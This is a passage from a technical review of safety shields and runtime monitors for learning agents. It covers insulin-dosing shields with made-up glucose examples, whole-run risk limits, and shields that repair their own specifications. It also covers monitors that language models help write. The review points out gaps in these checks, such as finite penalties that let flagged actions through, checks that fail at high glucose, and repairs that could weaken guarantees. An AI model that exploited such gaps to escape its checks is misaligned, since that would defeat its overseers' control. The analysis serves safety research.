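The paper includes a theorem about low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits an action only when the forecast stays at or above 70 + ε mg/dL, then after a permitted action the true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL for that period with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because the true glucose is at least the forecast minus ε whenever the assumed error bound holds. A shield threshold of 80 mg/dL allows for overestimates of up to 10 mg/dL.

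The theorem covers only permitted actions, but the agent can still take flagged ones. With a penalty of −5, a risky dose that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time still has a probability of about 6%. If the policy would have chosen it 99% of the time, the probability is 40%. A penalty of −10 reduces that to under 0.5%. Kwon and colleagues explain that finite penalties discourage risky actions while keeping alternatives available. The shields with formal guarantees described earlier would remove the risky dose altogether.

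The forecasts are also learned, and nobody has measured α. Kwon and colleagues justify the margin of 10 mg/dL as about twice the model's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main test. But in a separate test on new patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 2 to 4%. The average error for children is three times the safety margin, so the theorem gives little assurance of their safety. Kwon and colleagues use a learned model because the differences between patients are hidden and earlier shields typically need known dynamics.

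The agent makes 288 decisions a day, so even an α of 1% could allow about three failures a day. The theorem also doesn't ensure that a safe action will exist later, and the forecast may end before the insulin stops working. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* reports that insulin acts for two to eight hours, depending on the person.

The shield pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors near the boundary made it overreact with repeated corrections, so they rely on the policy's smoother control in that range. The pause has a limited effect because the simulator rejects insulin below 70 and the fixed rule discourages larger doses above 70. But no forecast checks small doses between 70 and 80, where glucose has little room to fall safely. The pause also means relying on the policy for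 new patients, for whom it had already proved unreliable.

A less obvious problem arises when glucose is already high, because the paper's definition of the highest predicted value includes the current reading. If glucose is already 270, the highest predicted value is above the upper threshold for every candidate dose. All candidates then receive the same penalty, so the shield no longer favours a safe dose over a dangerous one. Any doses outside the candidate list, which the shield has not checked, become more likely. If the software follows this definition, the check fails when glucose is high and people are tempted to stack insulin.

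### Three versions of the dosing rule

"Do not give more insulin while earlier doses are still working" has at least three plausible formal versions. The numbers below are examples.

- **A waiting time:** G(dose → G[5min, 55min] ¬dose). After each dose, the agent gives no other for an hour.
- **A cap on active insulin:** G(dose → active < 2). The agent gives a dose only if less than 2 units remain from earlier ones.
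- **A limit on predicted glucose:** G(dose → lowest_forecast ≥ 80). The agent gives a dose only if the forecast for the next two hours, including that dose, never falls below 80.

A monitor needs only a clock to check the waiting time. It needs a model of how insulin wears off to check the cap, and a model of how the patient responds to insulin and food to check the forecast. The last two formulas treat calculated values as sensor measurements, so any error in a model puts a false value in the trace. A rule about actual glucose, such as G(dose → G[0, 2h](glucose ≥ 70)), needs no forecast, but a monitor can't report a violation until glucose is already low.

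This simplified example of one afternoon shows how the verdicts can differ. The numbers are made up and are not medical advice. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, evenly over four hours. One gram of carbohydrate raises it by 4 mg/dL, evenly over two hours. The forecast is perfect under these assumptions, and each row assumes the patient received every earlier dose.

| Time | Glucose | Food | Proposed dose | Still active | One-hour wait | Cap of 2 units | Two-hour forecast |
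|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 120 | meal, 60 g | 6 units | 0 | allow | allow | allow |
| 12:30 | 150 | dessert, 20 g | 2 units | 5.25 | block | block | allow |
| 14:00 | 270 | none | 2 units | 4.25 | allow | block | allow |
| 16:00 | 90 | snack, 10 g | 1 unit | 1.25 | allow | allow | block |

The dessert dose is harmless because it matches the food. With this dose and no later ones, glucose returns to 120 by 16:30; without it, glucose would be 200 at that time. The waiting time and the cap both block the dose because neither accounts for food.

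The correction at 14:00 is a case of stacking. Glucose was about to come down to 120 without the extra dose. With it, glucose reaches 70 at 16:30 and would reach 40 at 18:00. The waiting time allows the dose because 90 minutes have passed. The forecast also allows it because the two-hour window ends at 16:00, when glucose is still 90. A four-hour forecast would have blocked it, but real forecasts become less accurate further ahead.

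By 16:00, only 1.25 units are still active, so the cap allows the snack dose. But the patient needs the snack to offset the earlier correction. With the snack alone, glucose levels off at 80. With the extra unit of insulin as well, it falls to 60 by 18:00 and 40 by 20:00, so the forecast blocks the dose.

Taken literally, the English sentence forbids all three later doses because some insulin is still active each time. This would block the harmless dose as well as the two harmful ones. A three-hour waiting time would forbid the same three doses in this example.

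The cap needs correct numbers as well as a correct formula. If the duration of insulin action is wrongly set to two hours, the software calculates that only half a unit is active at 14:00 and allows the harmful correction. *An Improved PID Algorithm* warns about this mistake, because a pump that underestimates active insulin will give too much.

The simulator results also suggest that a short wait between doses is not enough to prevent low blood sugar. All eight algorithms had to wait an hour between doses, but without a shield, simulated patients with type 1 diabetes still had low-blood-sugar events at rates of 7.6% to 13.4%.

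Real insulin pumps often adjust the size of a dose instead of blocking it. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* calculates active insulin as if it wears off at a steady rate, as in the example above, so 10 units with a four-hour duration leave 5 after two hours. It subtracts the active insulin from any correction dose. At 14:00, bringing glucose from 270 to 120 would take 3.75 units, but 4.25 are already active, so the pump would suggest no correction.

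The calculator in *AIDCare* subtracts active insulin from the whole dose, including the part for food:

dose = max(0, carbohydrates/ICR + (glucose − target)/ISF − active insulin)

up to a maximum dose. ICR is the number of grams that one unit covers (10 in this example) and ISF is the fall in glucose per unit (40). At 12:30, the formula gives 2 + 0.75 − 5.25, which is below zero, so the patient gets nothing for the dessert. The pump's rule would still cover it, because it subtracts only from the correction. On the other hand, the *AIDCare* formula correctly withholds the snack dose at 16:00.

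### Rules from earlier and related systems

Engineers have used such rules in monitors before. The cumulative limits that Chen and colleagues monitored for an artificial pancreas concern a whole day's glucose, but Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote 12 STL rules for individual insulin decisions. One of them is

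G((glucose < target ∧ glucose falling ∧ active insulin rising ∧ active insulin > β) → ¬increase_insulin)

A program learns the threshold β for each patient from simulated faults. In simulations, the monitor predicted hazards more accurately than several alternatives, and its corrections prevented 54% of the hazards.

However, the 12 rules forbid an increase in insulin only when glucose is below target and falling. They allow more insulin when glucose is above target, however much is already active, so the correction at 14:00 would violate none of them. The experiments could not reveal this gap for corrections after meals because the simulated patients ate nothing during the 12-hour runs.

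*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) combines all three versions of the rule. Its controller, TSODE, has a short wait between doses, a cap on active insulin and a 30-minute forecast with a margin based on past errors. If a proposed dose fails the forecast check, the program searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives no dose if it can't find one. This avoids the finite penalties that let Kwon and colleagues' agent take a flagged action.

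In simulated adults, TSODE kept glucose in range an average of 83.75% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 8.83% of the time. The averages for a conventional controller were 77.58% and 21.76%. TSODE was clearly better, but its patients still spent more than twice the recommended maximum of 4% of the time below range. A simpler rule, which gave a fixed amount of insulin for each meal, avoided low glucose completely but kept patients in range only 15% of the time.

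TSODE also skips its forecast check when glucose is high and rising. In the example above, glucose is 230 and rising at 13:30, so only the waiting time, the cap and a few fixed limits could block a correction then.

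## Shields when the model of the world is wrong or uncertain

If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing harm, it has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A shield that blocks only actions with a risk above 1% would permit all 100, but people who set safety rules usually care about the risk of the whole run.

A designer can get a per-step risk limit by dividing the limit for the whole run by the number of steps. Allowing at most 0.05% per step keeps the risk of a 100-step run at or below 5%, even if the risks are not independent. But this is stricter than necessary for an agent that needs only three risky steps, which could take a risk of 1.6% at each one and still stay below 5% overall.

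### Limiting the risk of a whole run

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that directly enforce a limit on the whole run. It assumes that the shield has an exact world model, including every probability.

In an example based on one of theirs, an agent passes two junctions and then a final stretch with an unavoidable 10% chance of an accident. At each junction it can take a safe road or a shortcut, and each shortcut has its own 10% chance of an accident. The risk of an accident over the whole run must not exceed 20%.

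| Shortcuts taken | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| one, at either junction | 19% |
| both | 27.1% |

The agent may therefore take the second shortcut only if it skipped the first, and a shield that uses only information about the current junction can't enforce that. One common design permits an action if the lowest risk achievable after it is at most, for example, double the lowest risk achievable before it. Each shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so this shield permits both.

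Memory solves this example but not the general problem. Suppose an agent enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and an action that is certain to cause harm, and the probability of harm over the whole run must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room, whether A or B, stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both rooms exceeds it.

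If the agent chooses the harmful action in room A and the shield blocks it, the shield may be interfering with an agent that was within the limit. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the harmful action in room B, which interferes with agents that would do harm only there. The shield observes one run, but the limit depends on what the agent would have done in runs that didn't happen.

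Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small environment in which no shield can both keep all agents within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. If the limit is zero, the ordinary shields described earlier do both.

A designer therefore has to give something up.

| Shield | What it assumes about runs it can't see | Does it always keep the limit? | What it permits |
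|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The agent would have acted as safely as possible | no | every safe policy, and some unsafe ones |
| Pessimistic | The agent would have acted as dangerously as possible | yes | in the tests, no more than a zero-risk shield |
| Saturated | The shield itself has settled which risks to permit there | yes | as much as it can without breaking the limit |

In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action in room A and never in room B. Another permits it in each room with a probability of up to 50%. Both keep within the limit, and neither could permit any more without exceeding it. Neither is mathematically preferable, so which risks are accepted depends on whoever builds the shield, or on the order in which the shield encounters them.

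Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields exist but have no algorithm that constructs one directly, so they work toward one in steps. Their program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and choices. It permits each choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. Choices early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for more useful ones that come later.

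The shield can also build this list while the agent runs, but it must wait until an episode ends before adding anything. In the two-room example, a shield that could update at once would permit the harmful action in room A because it had not permitted it in room B. If chance had sent the agent to room B instead, the shield would have permitted the action there for the same reason, so the agent would do harm whichever room it entered.

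The experiments used four simulated environments, three agents and three limits, for a total of 36 combinations. Agents with a per-action shield exceeded the whole-run limit in 12 of them. The table shows one agent, which delivers packages by drone and ignores safety. Without a shield, it has an accident in 24% of runs.

| Limit on the whole run | Zero-risk shield: actions allowed | Per-action shield: risk, actions allowed | Shield built from a log: risk, actions allowed |
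|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 1.0%, 22% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 5.0%, 26% |
| 20% | 21% | 24%, 100% | 20%, 66% |

The per-action shield interferes either almost as much as a zero-risk shield or not at all, while the shield built from a log uses the whole risk allowance. With a drone that flew at random, however, the log-based shield allowed no more than the zero-risk shield, probably because it permits only choices it has already examined in the same sequence, and a random agent rarely repeats a sequence.

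The computing requirements are moderate. The version that learns while running processed at least 700 queries a second and used less than half a gigabyte of memory in environments with up to 87,000 states.

### Probabilities that are known only within a range

Few designers know the exact chance of an accident. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability in the world model with a set of possible values and assume an adversary picks the worst value from each set at every step. A policy is safe if the probability of breaking the rule stays at or below a threshold p whatever the adversary picks. The rule can be any safety property in LTL.

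Their shield works with a budget of risk, which starts at p. Before each step, the agent proposes probabilities for its actions and also declares how much budget it wants to have in each state that might come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σ_a π(a) · max_{P ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_{s′} P(s′)·v_a(s′) ≤ y

where y is the current budget, π(a) is the probability of action a, 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities, and v_a(s′) is the budget that the agent declares for state s′ after action a. No state may get less than the lowest worst-case risk achievable from it, and a state in which the rule is already broken counts as 1.

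For example, suppose a shift at the press has an accident risk somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, a shift in the storeroom has none, and the budget is 5%. The shield has to assume 2%. After one shift at the press without an accident, the agent has at most (5 − 2)/0.98 ≈ 3.1% left, and after a second, about 1.1%. That is too little for a third shift, although the agent could still toss a coin to decide whether to work one. If better data showed that the risk was at most 0.5%, the shield would permit ten shifts.

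Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts is safe. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for every safe policy, the shield accepts one that earns essentially as much reward. Optimality requires that the program has calculated the lowest achievable risks exactly and that any simplified model preserves enough of the history.

Heck and colleagues' proof that this combination is impossible concerns a different kind of shield. In the two-room example, the agent now has to divide its 50% budget before it knows which room it will enter. To do harm in room A, it declares a budget of 1 for room A and 0 for room B. This gives the shield the agent's commitment for the room the agent never enters. The agent has to cooperate, so a designer can't put this shield around a finished agent that has no way to declare budgets.

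### Learning the ranges from samples

To find the sets, a program tries every action in every state many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The program makes the ranges wide enough that, with 95% confidence, every range contains its true probability.

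The probability ranges are wide at first. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, an accident that never occurs in 100 trials of an action could still have a probability of up to 10%. The upper bound falls to about 1% after 1,000 trials and 0.05% after 20,000.

Trials alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible. The designer must either specify in advance which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome, which lets the program rule out those that haven't appeared after enough samples. The second option is risky for rare harms, because the program may rule out an accident whose true probability is below the assumed minimum.

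Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action.

| Task | Rule | Required probability of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | At most 50 "fast" actions in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming with a danger level | The level, which moves partly by chance, never exceeds 20 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | Never step on a bomb | 50% |
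| Grid with bombs and medics | After any bomb, begin two consecutive steps with a medic within 10 steps | 99% |
| *Pacman* | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| *Pacman* with slippery moves | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

The streaming rule limits a total, and the medic rule requires treatment by a deadline, so these tasks are closer to cumulative and delayed harm than the tasks in most shield experiments.

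The comparison included a shield built from the true probabilities and one built by treating the observed frequencies as exact. With few or moderately many samples, the shield built from observed frequencies often failed to keep the rule with the required probability, even though its agent earned a good reward. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could build them. In slippery *Pacman*, small samples left the ranges so wide that no policy was provably safe, so the program could not build a shield. As the samples increased, the agent's reward with the robust shield approached its reward with the shield built from the true probabilities.

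The experiments included too few episodes to confirm that agents keep the strictest rule, the medic rule, the required 99% of the time, so the evidence for that figure is the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. An agent that kept the rule only 95% of the time would still have a 46% chance of a perfect score over 15 episodes.

The streaming rule has the same weakness as the coin toss at the noisy press. It restricts how likely a run is to exceed the limit, but not by how much. Since the agent needs to keep the limit in only half of its runs, it can toss a coin at the start and, if the coin lands heads, use "fast" at all 100 steps.

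All the samples came from a simulator that can start in any state and try any action, however dangerous. For a grid with 225 cells and five actions, taking 20,000 samples for each pair of cell and action would require 22.5 million trials. Nobody can collect such data on a real press, so the ranges would describe a simulator, and the 95% confidence would not cover differences between the simulator and the world. The insulin agents faced a similar gap with patients they had not trained on.

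### Assumptions that fail outright

A range of probabilities doesn't help if something happens that the model rules out. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield's guarantee ends after such an event, and the agent can then do anything. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, by Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, the shield detects the event and rewrites its own specification.

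They write specifications in GR(1), short for Generalised Reactivity of rank 1, a restricted part of LTL. Every GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment behaves thus, the system guarantees this":

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F Jₑ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F Jₛ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side the guarantees. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ limits what each step can be, given the previous one, and one or more J's each describe something that must keep happening.

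A specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. For GR(1), a program can check this and build the shield in polynomial time. For full LTL, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which would be far too slow for a repair while the agent waits.

### The mine pump

A pump keeps a mine from flooding, but running it in methane could cause an explosion. The original specification has four parts.

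| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | After high water, the pump runs at the next step |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | After methane, the pump is off at the next step |
| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two steps of pumping clear the high water |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never occur together |

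Here Y means "at the previous step". Assumption 2 holds during training, but after deployment high water and methane sometimes occur together. The guarantees then require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. The repair takes four steps.

1. A checker notices that the trace breaks assumption 2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened, in this case by deleting assumption 2.
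2. A second program checks whether the guarantees are still realisable. If they are, it builds a new shield and the repair is finished.
3. Here they aren't, so this program produces a counterexample, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken a guarantee. Guarantee 1 becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so the pump has to run only if there is no methane.
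4. The second program builds a shield from the new specification, and the agent carries on.

Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for 200,000 steps and tested it in the changed mine, with ten training runs per setting. The reward penalizes electricity costs, pump switching and high water, so it is always negative.

| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Episodes that kept the repaired rules |
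|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Shield with only the high-water rule | −669 | 0% |
| Shield with only the methane rule | −814 | 0% |
| Shield with both rules, where the agent decides if they conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules and no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

(The paper's description of the two single-rule shields reverses them, but its measurements fit the labels above.)

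The fourth row is the most useful comparison because that shield enforces the same original rules as the adaptive one. Its agents spent about 99% of their time in states without a conflict, but they pumped in the remaining 1%, which broke the methane rule in every episode. The adaptive shield avoided this, though its agents earned slightly less reward.

### Seaquest with a faster leak

In the second study, a submarine must rescue divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The tank holds 64 units, and the specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit per step under water. During the test, consumption doubles once the tank falls to 48 units. The repair changes the assumption to "one or two units per step".

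The agents trained for up to 10 million steps, with five training runs per setting.

| Shield | Reward before the change | Reward after it | Episodes after the change without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Considers only the oxygen level | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Considers oxygen and depth | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Designed for the faster rate from the start | 262 | 76 | 100% |
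| Adaptive | 225 | 59 | 100% |

The static shields had kept every training episode safe, but they failed almost completely after the change. The adaptive shield did about as well as one whose designer had known about the faster rate in advance, since the difference in reward is within the variation between training runs. Agents under both of these shields lost most of their reward, partly because they had learned routes that no longer worked.

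A shield may not be the only solution. CPO and PPO-Lag, two unshielded agents trained under a limit on average cost, also had oxygen left essentially 100% of the time after the change.

### Whether repair weakens the rule people asked for

An automatic repair could restore a guarantee by weakening it. Georgescu and colleagues answer that their method weakens assumptions first and changes the guarantees only if no strategy could satisfy them. They add that the changes are formulas an engineer can read, whereas an ordinary shield hides its assumptions. The mine pump example supports the first part of this answer, because a pump can't be on and off at the same step, so one of the rules had to be weakened.

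But logic alone does not determine which repair to choose. Changing guarantee 2 to G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump) would also remove the conflict, but the pump would then run in methane whenever the water was high. Georgescu and colleagues chose the other repair because they assumed that pumping in methane is the greater danger. Their outline of the algorithm does not supply this judgement about harm. A designer who relies on automatic repair would need to state in advance which rules the program must never weaken.

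The formal result does not protect against excessive weakening either. A repair counts as sound if the new specification is realisable, fits the observed trace, and has assumptions and guarantees that permit everything the old ones did. A repair that deleted every guarantee would meet all of these conditions, so any protection has to come from how the learning program searches.

The repaired pump rule also allows a delayed harm, because the water can keep rising while methane is present and the rule sets no limit on how long this lasts. At the fastest inflow, the water in the simulated mine rises from the high-water mark of 10 to the maximum of 18 in four steps, which is also the average length of a methane episode. The simulation doesn't track levels above 18, and it penalises each step of high water equally, whatever the depth, so the experiment doesn't measure what a long flood would do.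 Georgescu and colleagues consider adding a guarantee that high water always clears eventually. This guarantee is realisable only if they also assume that methane keeps clearing for two steps at a time, and no monitor can ever detect that this assumption has failed. They suggest warning the engineers if methane hasn't cleared for two steps in a row for a long time.

The objection is stronger in *Seaquest*. Georgescu and colleagues say they chose the level of 48 units so that the repair would not have to weaken any guarantee, but their figures suggest otherwise. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, and the divers wait at four depths.

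| Depth of the diver | Steps there and back | Oxygen at one unit per step | Oxygen at two units per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 44 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 68 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| 92 | 46 | 46 | 92 |

With a tank of 64 units, a submarine that uses two units per step can't reach the two deepest divers and return. Even if every dive starts at the slower rate and consumption doubles only when 48 units remain, the tank lasts 40 steps, and the deepest diver is 46 steps there and back. No shield can therefore satisfy both the oxygen rule and all four rescue goals with these figures, so a correct repair would have to weaken one of them. Protecting the oxygen is probably the right priority, but the submarine would then abandon some of the divers it was meant to rescue.

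The success rates can't show whether this happened. An episode of *Seaquest* counts as a success if the oxygen never runs out, whether or not the submarine rescues anyone, and an episode in the mine counts if it satisfies the repaired rules. The 100% scores therefore show that the adaptive shield enforces its final specification, but not that this specification still does what people wanted.

The repair also has to come in time. With 48 units left, a submarine at the bottom can still escape, because it needs 46 to surface at the faster rate. If the faster rate had begun with 40 units left, a submarine at the bottom would already have been lost. The original shield would have let it go there, because at the old rate it needed only 23 units to return.

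## Three systems that connect language to a running monitor

The designers of the mine pump and *Seaquest* shields wrote their rules directly in logic. Three other systems start from ordinary English and differ in who or what turns it into a rule. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024), a language model writes both the formula and the monitor. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses language models to translate a robot's commands, explain corrections and sometimes choose the commands, while experts write the rules. In *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), a program learns the rule from example runs, and a person corrects its mistakes.

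### Rules that look backwards

An LTL monitor often has to output "?" because its formula depends on future steps. Cohen and Peled avoid this by using past-time LTL, whose operators refer to steps up to the current one.

| Operator | Meaning at the current step |
|---|---|
| P p ("previously") | p held one step ago |
| O p ("once") | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
| H p ("historically") | p holds now and held at every earlier step |
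| p S q ("since") | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

Such a formula refers only to what has already happened, so it is either true or false at each step. "After an allergic reaction, never give the drug again" becomes H(drug → ¬P O reaction), meaning no dose so far came after a reaction. The limit of two loud steps in a row becomes H ¬(loud ∧ P loud ∧ P P loud).

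The monitor keeps one bit for each part of the formula, so it doesn't need to store the run. It computes the new bits from the latest event and the previous bits. For P p, it copies the previous bit of p. H p is true only if it was true before and p is true now.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loud | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P loud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P P loud | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
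| Whole formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula becomes false at step 5, matching the four-state automaton's result on the same trace. Past-time formulas also remove the problem at the end of a run. Two versions of the noise limit gave different results for a shift that ends after two loud steps, but their past-time forms give the same result because neither requires a third step.

The drawback is that a past-time rule can't require something to happen at an unspecified later time. It can express "the worker never goes more than four steps without a break" but not "the worker eventually gets a break." *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that "within k steps" can be written in past-time LTL, but that a limit on a rate over a rolling window needs either a finite encoding or a language that supports arithmetic.

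### A monitor that a language model writes and tests

In Cohen and Peled's system, GPT-4 carries out four steps.

1. It replaces the places and conditions in the sentence with letters, then translates the result into past-time LTL.
2. It splits the formula into its parts and writes one equation for each.
3. It writes a Python program that updates the bits. The prompt describes the update rules.
4. It writes two short traces from the English sentence, one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it, and runs the program on both. If a verdict is wrong, it writes a new program.

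The translation test used 30 of the 36 hard nl2spec sentences, rewritten in the past tense. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 translated 28 correctly, Gemini translated 14, and GPT-3.5 translated 13. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the design is now more interesting than the scores.

One of GPT-3.5's errors was the familiar one of omitting "always", written here as H. Cohen and Peled say that the clause then applies only to the first event, but by their update rules it applies to the latest one. For "wear ear muffs whenever it is loud", the monitor would output "false" during an unprotected step and return to "true" as soon as the worker put the muffs on, so anyone who looked only at the final verdict would miss the violation.

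After step 2, the model checks its work by counting the variables and operators in the formula and in its own equations, and starts again if the counts differ. With up to ten attempts, this raised the number of formulas GPT-4 got right from 25 to all 30, and GPT-3.5 from 11 to 23. The check can't catch every mistake, because swapping the two sides of a "since" operator leaves the counts unchanged. An ordinary parser would do step 2 without errors, so using a language model for it is mainly a test of what the model can do.

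The two traces in step 4 also test the meaning. In a separate trial, 78 of 90 traces meant to satisfy a sentence did so, and 85 of 90 meant to violate one did so. If the errors are independent, about 18% of pairs contain at least one wrong trace, so the test will reject many good monitors.

The paper tested all four steps on 15 sentences and compared each monitor with an established tool on 1,000 random traces. It reports that 94.34% of the monitors were correct, which is not a possible share of 15. The count was probably 14, or 93.3%. The self-test agreed with the true result in 11 cases and rejected a correct monitor in the other four. If 14 monitors were correct, the self-test passed ten of them and rejected the other four along with the only incorrect one.

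However, a test with one good trace and one bad trace can't show which reading of an ambiguous sentence is right. For "not in loud noise for too long", the model might write "quiet, quiet, quiet" as the good trace and "loud, loud, loud" as the bad one. A monitor would pass that test whether it allowed at most two loud steps in a row, two within any four consecutive steps, or two in total.

Cohen and Peled call their results preliminary, and later work addresses this weakness. *The Power of Reframing* (2026) describes LLMon, a tool for users who want to define their own temporal operator. A language model rewords the user's description in several ways and writes code for each. Like PICK, the tool then searches for traces on which the versions disagree. It describes the differences in words so that the user can choose a version.

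*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to company manuals, such as rules for booking travel. One model translates the manual into temporal formulas and limits on the details of each action. Another writes labelled test traces from the manual. An ordinary program compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels, and the translator can revise a formula or dispute a label. The result is a shield for software agents that act by calling tools.

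With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the share of airline tasks completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. Because the benchmark has its own evaluator, this result tests the translation as well as the enforcement. But Anand and colleagues stress that agreement between the two models doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

### Commands in English, rules from experts

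In Rodríguez and Sánchez's system, experts, not the language model, write the rules in LTL with comparisons between small whole numbers. A program builds the shield from these rules before the robot starts. At each step, an operator or a planning model gives a simulated four-legged robot a command such as "trot slowly and turn left". Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates the command into a 17-bit action. The shield compares the action with 20 bits that describe the surroundings, and either passes it on or corrects it. The language model then explains any correction in English.

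| Part | Field | Bits | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | feet on the ground, now and next | 8 | one bit per foot |
| Action | gait | 2 | walk, trot, pace, gallop |
| Action | speed | 4 | 0 to 15 |
| Action | turn, crouch, jump | 3 | one bit each |
| Surroundings | terrain | 2 | flat, rocky, slippery, soft |
| Surroundings | slope | 5 | 32 levels |
| Surroundings | obstacle proximity, wind, battery | 12 | 16 levels each |
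| Surroundings | outside disturbance | 1 | yes or no |

One rule is G(slippery → speed ≤ 3). If someone orders a fast gallop on slippery ground, the shield lowers the speed. A mistranslated command can make the robot do the wrong thing, but it can't change a rule. The command "Let's dance like a kangaroo" also becomes some valid action, which the shield checks like any other.

The main experiment used four robot models with 120 scenarios each. A scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

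| Who gave the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that received the explanations | 356 | 0 |

The shield guarantees zero violations, because the experiment counts violations of the same rules that the shield enforces. The result shows that the software works as designed, but not that the rules keep the robot upright. In another 160 scenarios with odd or vague commands, the unshielded robots had 104 "instability events", but the paper doesn't give the number for shielded robots. The shield lowered the robots' average speed from 10.95 to 7.08, and the results don't measure how well the robots still did what the operator asked.

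The explanations are useful. Over longer runs, they reduced by 59% the number of unsafe actions that the planning model proposed repeatedly. The timings are harder to believe. A translation supposedly took 3.6 milliseconds, which is very short for a call to a large language model, and no operator can give 50 commands a second. Perhaps the simulation reused stored translations.

### What the bits leave out

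A formula can only distinguish situations that the designer's chosen propositions distinguish. If two bits encode the terrain as one of four labels, wet rocks have to count as either "rocky" or "slippery". If the software labels them "rocky", the speed limit for slippery ground doesn't apply. Wet grass and sheet ice get the same label, and therefore the same speed limit.

The obstacle field records distance on a 16-level scale. It doesn't record whether the obstacle is ahead or behind, moving or still, a wall or a child. An expert could write "slow down near obstacles" but not "slow down near people", and most rules about hurting someone need to distinguish people from other obstacles.

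"Speed" is a field of the action, so it holds the speed the robot is told to go, and the surroundings don't include its actual speed. Suppose the robot is galloping at speed 15 when the ground turns slippery. The shield immediately lowers the commanded speed to 3, which satisfies the formula from that step on, although the robot may slide for several metres. As in the example of the car at the cliff, the model leaves out momentum.

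The encoding does not even cover all of the paper's own examples. Rodríguez and Sánchez show why a shield needs memory with rules such as "If slipping persists for several timesteps, force a stop". None of the 37 bits records slipping, unless the disturbance bit stands for it.

Propositions can also be too broad. One rule in Anand and colleagues' manual forbids flights on routes under 500 kilometres. If the proposition is just "the distance is short", checking one short route bans flights on every route from then on. Their system therefore ties each proposition to a particular origin and destination. Similarly, in a hospital rule, "a reaction has occurred" has to refer to the patient about to get the drug.

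Cohen and Peled's system has no such link. The language model turns "the repair station" into q1, and the monitor must then be given the value of q1 at every step. The system doesn't specify who or what decides when the robot counts as being at the station.

### "Eventually" and a deadline

One of the SafeTap rules is "High speed must eventually be followed by stabilization". With the paper's thresholds, it becomes

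G(speed > 10 → F speed ≤ 5)

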